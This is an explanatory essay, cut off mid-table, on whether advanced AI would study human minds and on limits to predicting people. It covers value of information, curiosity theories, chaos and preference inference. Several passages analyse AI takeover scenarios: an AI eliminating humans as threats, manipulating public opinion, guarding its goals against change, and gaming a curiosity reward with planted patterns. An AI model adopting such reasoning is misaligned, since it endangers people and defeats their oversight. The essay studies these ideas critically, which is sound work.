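# Whether advanced AI would study human minds, and whether it matters how well machines can read us

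## The question and the background it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, engineers and company founders have argued for years about how one would behave. Some writers expect it to study people and their minds closely. A few, including Elon Musk, add that it would keep humanity around because humanity is interesting. A more practical debate concerns existing technology, such as software that turns brain recordings into words, language models that infer personal details from what someone writes, and the profiles companies build of their users. Both debates raise worries about how well machines can read people, and the question of whether it is good that this is still difficult.

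People who discuss this often run three claims together:

- An advanced AI would want to understand human minds.
- It would be able to.
- It matters for safety or privacy that machines cannot fully do so now.

A used-car sale shows that wanting to know someone's mind, being able to read it, and the knowledge making a difference can each occur without the other two. A buyer has privately decided to pay no more than $12,000. At a dealership with fixed prices, a nosy trainee might badly want to know her limit but have no way to find it out or use it. A veteran there might be able to guess any customer's limit in a minute but have stopped caring years ago, and the guess wouldn't change the price. At a dealership that haggles, a trainee might be neither curious about her limit nor able to guess it. But if she let it slip, he would ask $12,000 for a car he would otherwise have sold for $10,500,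 so keeping it secret is worth $1,500 to her.

The claim about safety and privacy is about what would change if the other side learned what it doesn't know about a person. That change could help or harm the person. The same buyer has three children and a large dog, and a salesman who doesn't understand this will sell her the wrong car. *Opacity* here means the degree to which a machine cannot work out what a person thinks, wants or will do. More opacity may be good or bad for the person.

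### Goals and human models

Most writers who ask what an AI would "want" are asking what goals it would pursue, which need not involve feelings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any goal. A *terminal goal* (Bostrom writes "final") is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people with very different aims all do it because the trouble from skipping it would interfere with those aims.

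Studying people could be a terminal goal or an instrumental one. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would be terminal, and he lists scientific curiosity among the traits we shouldn't take for granted in a superintelligence. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any terminal goal, so a superintelligence might care only about the decimal places of pi. Even that system might need to know a good deal about the people who could switch it off. The difference matters to those people because an AI with a purely instrumental interest in them would have no reason to keep studying them once learning more would no longer change what it does. An AI with terminal curiosity about them might never stop.

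A *human model* is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict human thought, approval or behaviour. The AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant would like to see more work on AI that does without such models. Their example of one, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, is a program that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They distinguish predicting approval from knowing what people want on reflection, because people approve of things in a hurry and on little information. An AI can develop a human model without anyone designing it. They think this is much more likely if the AI learns from human text and video than if it learns in a computer-generated virtual world, and today's chatbots all learned from human text.

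### Three levels of understanding a person

A machine might understand a person in the sense that it can predict her behaviour, including what she will say, buy, approve of or vote for. It might read the content of her thoughts, such as the sentence she is silently rehearsing or the face she is picturing. Or it might know how her particular brain works in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer.

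Anders Sandberg and Bostrom supplied a useful vocabulary for this in 2008, in a roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on whole brain emulation, which means a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. They describe a system by a state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f* and produces outputs by a rule *g*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

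Here *I* stands for the inputs and *O* for the outputs. A second system *simulates* the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and a closely matching start. It *emulates* the first only if its internal rule is also the same as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. In these terms, predicting a person's behaviour means getting *O* right, reading her thoughts means inferring part of *x* at a given moment, and knowing the mechanism means knowing *f*.

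Many different rules produce the same outputs, so a machine can predict well using the wrong mechanism. Ashby (1956) writes in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that "the behaviour does not specify the connexions uniquely". His example is a circuit with two relays, which are switches operated by an electric current, where current should flow between two terminals only when both relays are on. Two contacts in series will do this, but so will any number of more roundabout circuits, and someone who only tests the terminals can't tell which circuit is inside.

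*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) applies the point to a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the brain of the person who wrote it. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a stranger case. In 2026, Bing Wen Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington connected a simulation of a nematode worm's nervous system to a digital fruit fly's body and successfully trained the combination to walk. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that the right brain controls a simulated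 body.

For some purposes, a machine doesn't need to work the way a human mind does. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* argues that what matters is whether machines can predict and steer the world, and cites the chess computer Deep Blue, which found winning moves by a very different method from Garry Kasparov's. A machine that could forecast a person's choices might outmanoeuvre her even if its inner workings were nothing like hers.

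A machine could also read thoughts without being able to predict behaviour, or predict behaviour without reading thoughts. A man who silently rehearses his resignation speech every morning may stay in the job for twenty years. A machine that picked up every word of the speech would have a small part of *x* and would still need something like *f* to forecast what he will do. His supermarket, meanwhile, can forecast his Friday shopping accurately without any access to his thoughts. Current non-surgical recordings of brain activity don't reveal the mechanism either. Zanichelli and colleagues give little space to fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and EEG, which picks up electrical activity at the scalp, because neither can resolve single neurons.

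Having the mechanism comes closest to having the rest as well, since the owner of a working emulation could run it and watch. But Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaotic dynamics to make an emulation drift away from the original, so that it would do what the person might well have done without matching what she did. They also think someone could have the database an emulation needs, covering the brain's components and the local rules by which they change, and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence. They concede that building an emulation would in practice take some understanding of what the components are for, if only to know which data to collect. Neuroscientists have already faced a small version of this problem. According to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), they have found that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough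 to work out what a system computes.

### In what sense a person is a black box

Engineers call a device a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. In Ashby's version, an engineer faces a sealed box with terminals, applies whatever voltages he likes, watches the results and deduces what he can. A child can likewise learn to work a door handle without seeing the latch. The investigator gets only a timed list of inputs and outputs, which Ashby calls a protocol, and everything those inputs and outputs can reveal about the box comes from reworking that list. Ashby counts a psychiatric interview as a protocol.

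A person is a black box to a machine in the sense that it records what she does but not the thinking behind it. A chatbot receives her messages and sends replies, and a shopping site records her clicks and how long she paused over them. She can choose to describe her thinking, but the description is also an output.

How opaque a person is to a machine depends on which of her outputs it can observe. A camera, a heart-rate monitor or a brain scanner each gives the machine another kind of output to record, and the same person may be easy to read about her spending but unreadable about her grief. Ashby similarly notes that a radio set has one diagram of connections for someone who investigates it electrically and another for someone who investigates it mechanically.

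People are also harder to study than a radio because they learn, and nobody can return them to an earlier state. Someone who has heard a question can't hear it for the first time again. Psychologists get around this by using a new subject, which works, Ashby observes, because they are usually studying the species and not the individual. A machine with millions of users can do the same and learn a great deal about people in general, but it can't observe any one of them twice from the same starting state.

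AI systems have the same reputation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that they were inscrutable "black boxes". But the phrase means something different for AI, because whoever holds a neural network's files can copy and inspect every number in it. These numbers are the *weights*, which set how strongly one artificial neuron influences another, and the *activations*, which are the values the neurons take as the network processes an input.

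Chris Olah, who studies the insides of such networks, listed the advantages of this work over neuroscience in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Olah can record every neuron's responses to millions of inputs without noise, and the neurons will be unchanged when he returns to them later. He can also read the strength of each connection, which is missing from a *connectome*, a map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. Researchers can switch off chosen neurons to test their effects; in one experiment that Olah cites, this removed trees and windows from the pictures a network generated. Colleagues on another continent can examine the same neuron. By contrast, Zanichelli and colleagues found that by 2025 no method had recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons at once in any organism, including the worm.

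*The case for radical optimism about interpretability* reverses the comparison by imagining AIs that are as hard to study as brains. Nobody can copy, pause or re-run them. Researchers get at most ten electrodes per machine, each much larger than the circuits it touches, and must use 1960s technology. Real brains can't be copied or re-run either, but the limits on electrodes and technology understate modern neuroscience, which can use dense probes to record from several thousand neurons at a time.

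A researcher may be able to read every weight in a large network and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer. An ordinary customer of an AI company sees only inputs and outputs. Developers can therefore inspect an AI's internals, though they understand them poorly, while nearly no one can inspect a person's mind. Whole brain emulation would end that difference, because whoever held the emulation file could pause, copy and re-run a human mind as Olah does a network.

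### What evidence can show about a machine nobody has built

Nobody can test a superintelligence, so all the evidence about one is indirect, and we have little except theory to tell us what it would want. A theoretical argument can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, for instance that agents with very different terminal goals would all find certain information useful. It can't establish whether those assumptions will fit the system that somebody eventually builds. Bostrom predicts the instrumental goals a superintelligent agent would pursue but not its specific actions, because it might find plans that no human has thought of. Theory is more reliable about the limits on what a superintelligence could learn. If two mechanisms behave identically through every channel an observer has, the observer can't tell them apart through those channels, however intelligent it is.

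Brain experiments mostly set a lower limit on how well machines could read minds. When a program recovers words from a brain recording, the information must have been available to it, and a more capable system could presumably extract at least as much. A failure proves much less, because the method may have been poor or the data insufficient. Failure sets an upper limit only when the instrument is the obstacle. A superintelligence could not recover from a scan what the scanner never registered, though it might make a good guess from other sources.

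Behavioural experiments, in which a system predicts people's choices or tries to change their minds, also give a lower bound on how well machines can read us, and they don't require a brain scanner. They measure success at a particular task but reveal little about how the system achieved it. After the worm-and-fly result, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommended asking whether a randomly connected network could do the same thing. A similar check is useful here, because an impressive prediction counts for less if a crude rule of thumb would have made it too.

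Only the observation of deployed systems covers very large numbers of people in their ordinary lives, and it matters most for privacy. It can show what machines already infer about people and how those inferences are used. But the motives involved are those of the companies. The fact that a firm profiles its customers to sell them things is no reason to think that an AI with its own goals would be interested in people.

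## Reasons an advanced AI would have to study people

An AI with its own goals would need its own reason to study people, and decision theory offers a way to measure how strong that reason is. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. Let *X* be an unknown fact, such as how people will react to a plan, and let U(a, X) be the utility of action *a*, meaning how well it serves the agent's goals. Then:

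VOI = E[max U(a, X)] − max E[U(a, X)]

Here *max* means picking the best action, and E is the average over the possible values of X, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the expected utility of the best action chosen after learning X. The second is the expected utility of the best action chosen now.

Suppose an AI runs a city's buses and is choosing between two plans, which it scores by their outcomes. The safe plan keeps most of the timetable and scores 6. The bolder plan redraws the routes and scores 10 if passengers accept it, but 0 if they object, because the council then cancels it. The AI thinks the two reactions are equally likely, so the bolder plan has an expected score of 5 and the AI chooses the safe one. If it knew the reaction beforehand, it would redraw the routes when passengers were going to accept and choose the safe plan when they weren't, for an average score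 of 8. Perfect knowledge of their reaction would therefore raise its expected score from 6 to 8.

A forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, whether the passengers would accept the bolder plan or object to it, is worth 1. When it predicts acceptance, the bolder plan has an expected payoff of 8, and the AI chooses it. When it predicts objection, the bolder plan has an expected payoff of 2, and the AI takes the safe 6. Each forecast comes up half the time, so the average is 7, which is 1 more than the safe plan pays. A forecast that is right 60 percent of the time or less is worth nothing, because the AI would do no better than by always choosing the safe plan. So a machine can benefit from reading people imperfectly, but if people are opaque enough, trying to read them gains it nothing.

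Now suppose the council loses the power to cancel. The bolder plan is then worth 10 whether or not anyone objects, so the AI chooses it. The passengers are as hard to read as before, but the forecast and even perfect knowledge of their opinions are worth 0, because neither could change the AI's choice.

The AI also gains little from studying people it can already predict. If the council still had its veto but the AI put the chance of acceptance at 95 percent, perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.3. The 80 percent forecast would be worth nothing, because the bolder plan would remain the better choice even if the forecast was that the council would object.

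In this kind of model, information never has negative value, since an agent can always ignore it. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook on artint.info, explains that a noisy source can't be worth more than perfect information. Finding out what passengers think is therefore worth at most 2 to the bus AI, whether it uses a questionnaire or a brain scanner.

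Bostrom warns that the model's assumptions often fail in practice, including the assumption that other agents can't see what the agent knows or how it thinks. If the passengers found out that the AI was profiling them, they might turn against the safe plan too, and the AI would have done better to stay ignorant. Knowledge also takes time and storage. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

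The philosophical essay *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) argues that even followers of David Hume, who thought that reason can't tell us what to desire, agree that every rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps with any goal. That is plausible for knowledge in general, but it doesn't follow that every agent wants knowledge of people. We need more specific reasons to conclude that.

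### Instrumental reasons

**Predicting people who can help or hinder.** The bus AI needs to predict people because they can block its plan. An AI might also need to predict people it relies on. To do without human labour, AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects this to be a fairly late milestone. Until then, an AI that wants to keep running has reason to care whether miners and chip engineers turn up for work.

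Planning around people mostly requires knowing how they behave, and often only how they behave on average. A factory manager can plan for three absences on a Monday without knowing who will be ill. But an AI might want to know a great deal about one engineer if she could shut down its data centre.

An AI would stop needing people's help once AIs could maintain and expand their own industry, but it might need to predict opponents for longer. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), considers the possibility that people would build a second superintelligence with different goals from the first. An AI that no longer needed human labour would still have to watch for that until its defences were good enough or no people were left. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose only goal is to calculate pi would often have an instrumental reason to eliminate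 potential threats, which might include humans.

**Persuading people.** Persuasion can be worth more than prediction. artint.info defines the *value of control* as what an agent gains by being able to set something it could previously only guess at. If the bus AI could always make the passengers accept the bolder plan, with no loss to itself, it would get 10 every time. That is 4 more than it gets now, and twice the gain from knowing their reaction perfectly.

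Controlling something can also destroy the information it provides. In the textbook's fire-alarm example, an agent can check for smoke before deciding whether to call for help. If it instead has to decide whether there will be smoke, without knowing about the fire, its expected utility falls from −22.6 to −23.2, because the smoke is no longer evidence of a fire. Similarly, passengers' objections might have been the bus AI's only warning that the new routes would strand hospital staff at night. If it persuaded everyone to support the routes, it would get its approval but lose that warning. An AI that cares whether the buses work therefore has some reason to leave people's opinions alone, but an AI that only needs the council's signature does not have this reason.

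An AI trying to persuade people has to know what moves them, but not necessarily how their brains produce the response. Arguments that work on most people might achieve much of what it wants, and persuasion experiments can test how much personal detail adds. The AI stops needing this knowledge when nobody's agreement matters any more, or when it has an easier way to get agreement, such as paying for it.

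**Carrying out people's wishes.** An AI with the goal of doing what people want has to find out what that is. It needs to do more than predict what they will approve because, as Kumar and Garrabrant argued, people approve of things in a hurry and on little information. A bus passenger may say yes in June to fewer stops and faster journeys, then regret it in January when she has to walk an extra half mile to her stop. To serve her well, the AI would have to know what she would think of the change after considering that walk in winter.

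The essay from Oxford University Press goes further, arguing that superintelligences could reliably benefit us only if they understood "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that can fail and experiences that can be pleasant or distressing. This may be too strict, since a vet can treat a dog's pain without knowing what it is like to be a dog. But the argument depends mostly on the word "reliably". A superintelligence would face choices that nobody has faced before, and a system that had only learned which treatments usually work might get those choices wrong.

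People's wishes change, so this need could last as long as there were people and the AI kept its goal. The essay suggests that the AI might lose that goal if, in trying to understand the universe, it discovered some higher purpose and set us aside "reluctantly". On Bostrom's account this is less likely, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present terminal goals if it still has them later, which gives it an instrumental reason to protect them from change. But this only helps people if the AI had the right goal from the start. An AI that wants to calculate pi has no such reason to find out what anyone wants, except while its owners' satisfaction keeps it switched on.

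**Learning how brains learn from little data.** Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. Bostrom expects many kinds of agent to want to improve their own thinking, and an AI that wanted to learn more from less data might study how brains do it. Of the reasons to study people, this one probably requires the most physical detail, because the AI would need to find the mechanism itself, the rule *f* by which a brain changes from one moment to the next. But it wouldn't need any particular person's brain. A few volunteers would be enough, and their private thoughts wouldn't matter. Animal brains might also provide much of the answer.

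An AI would no longer need to study brains once it could learn as efficiently as they do, even by a method not based on them. Bostrom thinks an agent would value better thinking most when it had very ambitious goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. The AI's interest in brains would therefore come mostly before superintelligence. After that, it would probably have little left to learn from people about learning.

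**Estimating what other civilisations are like.** In *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a discussion thread collecting reasons AIs might depend on people, one contributor claims that many superintelligences would study their own origins intensely to work out what kinds of aliens they might meet. Humanity would be their best-documented example of a species that evolved, developed technology and built AI.

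Such a meeting could be a very long way off. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* draws on the "grabby aliens" model of Robin Hanson and colleagues, in which expansionist civilisations are so rare and so young that light from them hasn't reached us yet. More might appear later, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. Even without believing that they exist, the AI would have some reason to prepare if it thought there was a real chance of meeting them and being wrong about them would be harmful.

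An AI that studied people to learn what aliens might be like would mostly need details about the species, such as how intelligence evolved, how societies compete, and what people did when they could build machines smarter than themselves. One person's secret thoughts would add almost nothing. Humanity is also only one example of an intelligent species, and an AI that expected to meet alien AIs whose makers were long gone might learn more from studying other AIs.

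*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that human evolution and culture could provide unique data, but concedes that it is unclear when people would stop being valuable to the AI. Collecting the data might take far less time than using it. Another contributor to the thread notes that storing detailed scans of humanity seems to require few resources compared with those of the Solar System. An AI with a good archive could return to it with new questions a million years later.

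### Curiosity as a terminal goal

A curious AI might keep studying people after the knowledge stopped being useful. How long it continued would depend on what it found rewarding to learn.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has a theory of curiosity precise enough to build into a machine. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he defines the reward for curiosity as the improvement in an agent's ability to compress its observations. Compressing data means writing it in fewer bits without losing any of it, which is possible only if the data contains some regularity. For instance, Newton's law of gravity takes a few lines to write down and saves a lot of space in any record of falling apples.

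Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it observes. A compressor looks for regularities in the stored history, and whenever it finds a way to shorten it, the agent receives a reward in proportion to the bits saved. A separate part of the system learns which actions lead to the most reward. In simplified form:

reward = L(old compressor, history) − L(new compressor, history)

L is the number of bits needed to write down the compressor and everything it fails to predict. Both compressors have to work on the same history, including the newest observations. Otherwise the agent would seem to be doing worse because it had more to store.

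Such an agent might watch a man leave for work on a thousand mornings, sometimes by tram and sometimes by bicycle. At first it sees no pattern, so it needs about a thousand bits to record his choices, one per morning. Then it notices that he cycles exactly when the forecast is dry. It already has the forecasts, so it can replace the thousand bits with a rule that takes, say, fifty, and it earns a reward of 950. It earns nothing for the next thousand mornings, because the rule already predicts them. His neighbour chooses by tossing a coin. Her record takes a thousand bits however long the agent studies it, so the agent never earns a reward from it.

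Pure noise is therefore as dull as complete familiarity. Schmidhuber compares an agent that always sits in the dark with one in front of a screen of white noise. Neither can improve its compression, so both are bored, even though the noise is full of information and surprise in Claude Shannon's standard mathematical sense. He thinks people choose music in the same way, avoiding both songs they have just heard ten times and songs so strange that they sound like noise.

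In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) describes an agent in a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains a white noise generator. The agent soon learns to open the next red box and ignore the blue ones.

On Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, people would interest an AI to the extent that they contained regularities it hadn't found yet but could find. It would lose interest in anyone it had figured out, anyone it couldn't figure out after a reasonable effort, and anyone who took more effort than something else just as rewarding. An AI that studied people for instrumental reasons might behave quite differently. It might put a lot of effort into understanding someone it couldn't read if that person could switch it off.

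In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he expected them to be much more interested in other AIs.

AIs might not even be interested in people for that long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, raised an objection with Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains it. An AI that wanted simple explanations for its observations could build huge numbers of devices that each produce complicated output from a short "seed", as a computer's random number generator does, and then reveal the seed. The output would look like noise until the seed gave it a very short explanation.

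Schmidhuber's formula seems to let an AI earn reward by learning patterns it planted itself. A device that printed a million bits from a hundred-bit seed would earn the AI almost a million bits of reward as soon as it learned the seed, whereas the cyclist took nearly three years to earn it 950. A designer could try to prevent this, perhaps by refusing to reward such patterns. The AI would then look for the next easiest source of learnable patterns, and there is no particular reason why that should be people. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* makes the same point about any drive towards what is interesting. Musk's claim that a curious AI would keep humanity around, which the blogger Scott Alexander disputes, therefore requires the AI's curiosity to favour people over everything else it could study or make.

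### Gathering information without curiosity

A superintelligence might gather information without being curious. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human-like curiosity is only one way to motivate an agent to investigate. ("Convergent" is Bostrom's word for instrumental goals that help with almost any terminal goal.) Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gathering information is essential, since an agent that never investigated anything could die of some fact it hadn't learned. But an AI could also estimate the value of information and act on the result. They think people overlook this option because they picture only a mind that delights in discovery or one that never looks into anything.

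An AI could learn from past discoveries which kinds of things are worth investigating. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to the objection that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery before making it, as when someone digs up an odd patch of dirt for no good reason and finds buried treasure. They argue that we can only think of such cases because we already know that investigating certain things tends to be useful. An AI could adopt a policy of always investigating a strange squawking in the bathroom, but digging up discoloured ground only when that took little effort, and adjust the policy as results came in.

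They also doubt that human curiosity works very well. For a long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning. Students today often find the real explanation boring because it is full of mathematics, though it is far more useful. Our sense of wonder evolved long before anyone studied physics.

An AI without curiosity would also have little reason to acquire it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a person taking a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get somewhere, and someone who took the pill might keep opening and closing them instead of going anywhere. They make a similar argument about happiness. An AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes could foresee that a happier version of itself would be glad of the change, but it would refuse because it would also foresee that the change would lead to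 fewer cubes.

An AI like this could still study things on an enormous scale. Another of their examples is a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe until further improvements became negligible, then make the best one repeatedly until the end of time. If it had instrumental reasons to study people, it might do so just as thoroughly and stop just as abruptly.

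All this makes a good case that intelligence doesn't require curiosity. But training might still make the AIs that companies build curious. Language models learn from the writing of curious people, and developers sometimes reward AIs for exploring. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this, saying that language models may come to value some instrumental strategies as ends in themselves, as humans did. In a note, they add that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about gathering information. They expect these to look different from human curiosity, but an AI wouldn't need human feelings to keep studying people for no further purpose.

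Developers may also have practical reasons to build curiosity in. Schmidhuber agrees that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would discover curiosity for itself to the extent that it was useful. But he argues for building it in from the start when agents have limited computing power and rewards are rare, because they could take far too long to learn it themselves. He reports that in experiments between 1991 and 2002, rewarding agents for learning substantially sped up their progress towards their other goals.

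Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that started out with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation once it could. This depends on the kind of drive. If the AI investigates things out of habit, and the habit only serves its other goals, replacing it with a better method is an improvement. If the AI values discovery for its own sake, the titanium-cube argument implies that it would keep the drive, because it would foresee that its successor would make fewer discoveries of the kind it cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they expect the pressure towards efficiency to affect AIs that don't otherwise prefer the emotional way of doing things.

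It would be hard to tell which kind of drive a given AI had. A chatbot that writes "I'd love to hear more about your childhood" may only be predicting what an interested person would write. A better test would be whether the system gives up something it values to learn a fact that can't affect any of its other goals. The bus AI would seem to value knowledge for its own sake if it kept paying for passenger surveys after the council had lost its veto and the AI had no other use for the answers. Even then, the surveys might be a habit left over from training, which a more capable system would notice and drop.

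If an AI did become curious, it could be curious about almost anything. Human writing is full of biography, gossip and arguments about why people do what they do, so a language model that picked up curiosity from that writing might also pick up an interest in people. An AI that learned to explore by finding new rooms in a video game would have much less reason to be interested in people.

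## Limits on what any observer can learn about a mind

An AI with good reasons to study people might still fail to understand them, and some writers argue that it would have to fail, however intelligent it was. Such an argument must hold for any instrument the AI might invent. The computer scientist Aaronson (2013) proposes a suitable standard in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. Roughly, he calls a system predictable if some physically possible technology would let an outside observer learn enough about it, without destroying it, to give well-calibrated probabilities for what it will do. Well-calibrated means that events the observer rates at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. The observer doesn't have to be certain, so someone who gives a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads meets the standard.

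### Complexity, irreducibility and chaos

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. *AI Needs Us?*, an essay posted online, suggests that a human life may be like the coin tosses, so that a program capturing every moment and thought would have to be as long as the life itself.

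Much of a person's life can be compressed, since most people sleep every night and buy the same bread every week. But even a life that couldn't be compressed at all could be easy to store, and Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to how hard something is to forecast. The digits of pi have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print them indefinitely, yet nobody knows most of them.

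Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse in the year 2500 without simulating every day until then. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if it allows no such shortcut, so that the only way to find its state after a million steps is to work through all of them. *AI Needs Us?* says that people and societies are probably irreducible. Nobody has proved this, and it would limit prediction less than it seems to. A computer that ran an exact copy of a brain at a hundred times normal speed would take no shortcuts, but it would still get through the next hundred days in one.

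A system can also be irreducible in detail but easy to predict in outline. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld showed this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, using cellular automata made of rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. Each cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for choosing that value, and for 240 of them Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser automaton that correctly tracked some feature of whole blocks of cells.

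Rule 146, for instance, makes patterns that look random. But if an observer groups the cells in threes and notes only whether all three are 1, the pattern becomes simple, because solid patches just shrink from both ends. A solid run of 3,000 ones disappears after 1,500 steps, whatever the cells around it do. The result was much less impressive for rule 110, the only one of the 256 rules that the researchers knew to be irreducible. Its predictable coarse version tracked only a five-cell pattern that the rule never produces. So irreducibility doesn't make a system unpredictable at every scale, but this doesn't show which questions about people have easy answers.

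Chaos is a more serious obstacle. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles at every step, it reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, *E*, after *n* steps:

n = log₂(E / e)

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides *e* by 1,000, which adds log₂(1,000), or about ten, to *n*. If each step takes an hour, a forecast that used to fail after ten hours now fails after twenty. To reach thirty hours, the forecaster needs another thousandfold improvement.

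Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically, and errors in describing its rotation grow by a factor of about 2.7 every hundred days. A description 10⁵⁸ times finer would extend predictions by only about 37 years, based on the figures used in Berry's *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (2001). Billiard balls are much harder to predict. After six or seven collisions, a ball's path depends on the gravity of the people walking around the table, according to Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*.

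Intelligence can't get around this arithmetic, because the errors grow in the system itself, not in the observer's reasoning. It is less clear how far it applies to people. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, notes that researchers disagree about how much chaos there is in a healthy brain. People also correct many small disturbances themselves. A woman who leaves home a minute late for the 8:15 train walks faster and catches it. An observer can forecast that she will arrive at work even if it is impossible to forecast her exact footsteps.

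Aaronson discusses two other possible obstacles to prediction. A person who learns of a prediction about her can defy it, and predicting her might take as much computing power as she uses to decide. Neither would do much to stop a superintelligence, which could keep its forecasts to itself and would presumably have computing power to spare. Aaronson also explores whether chaos and the limits of quantum measurement might make it impossible to copy a mind perfectly. He treats this as an open scientific question and warns that the philosophical puzzles copying would create are not evidence that it can't be done.

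### Whether an AI would keep people because it can't predict them

*AI Needs Us?* uses complexity, irreducibility and chaos to argue that a superintelligent AI wouldn't destroy humanity. The author assumes that the AI wants to learn as much as possible. Its model of humanity would always leave something out, as a map does. A rough model might be enough for routine purposes, but a small invention or a cultural shift could make its predictions wrong. The AI would therefore keep people alive so it could continue observing them.

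A commenter on the essay points out that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would have to build ever larger computers, and it could make them from the atoms in human bodies. The commenter concludes that the argument "proves too much". There is more to learn about almost everything, and an AI with limited resources would have to choose what to learn.

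The author answered that a superintelligence would rather study complex things, and that humanity is more complex than pi. This is true on Kolmogorov's measure, but random noise is more complex still, and even Schmidhuber's curious agent would ignore noise. The author may have meant structure that the AI hasn't worked out yet, but an AI could create such structure itself, as Schmidhuber's agent could. According to a similar reply, the most interesting things would be those that somebody designed to be interesting, and humanity, like rocks and planets, is a relic that no superintelligence optimised for this.

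One commenter expected an AI to need real people only until it had calibrated its simulations of them, and then to switch off the simulations too once it had the data. The author doubted that the calibration could succeed. The commenter agreed that even a good simulation might need an original to check it against, and imagined thousands of planets where real people lived under artificial skies, as in *The Truman Show*. People would survive in that case but wouldn't control their own lives.

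The essay's argument also assumes that the details missing from the AI's model are worth having. An AI that studied people only for instrumental reasons would have little use for those details once it had removed humanity. The argument therefore works only for an AI that values knowledge of people for its own sake, and values it more than anything else it could do with the same resources.

### Behaviour and what a person wants

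Even an AI that could forecast everything a person does might not know what she wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a person's *reward function* from her behaviour. This is a score for each action in each situation, representing her wants. Most methods assume that she pursues high scores well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her skill and all her biases. Together these produce her *policy* π, which is what she would do in every situation:

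p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to work out *p* and *R*. Suppose a woman orders soup whenever a café offers her soup or salad. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of soup to her | Value of salad to her | How she chooses | What she orders | What she would like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Soup | Soup |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Soup | Salad |
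| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine | Soup | Either |

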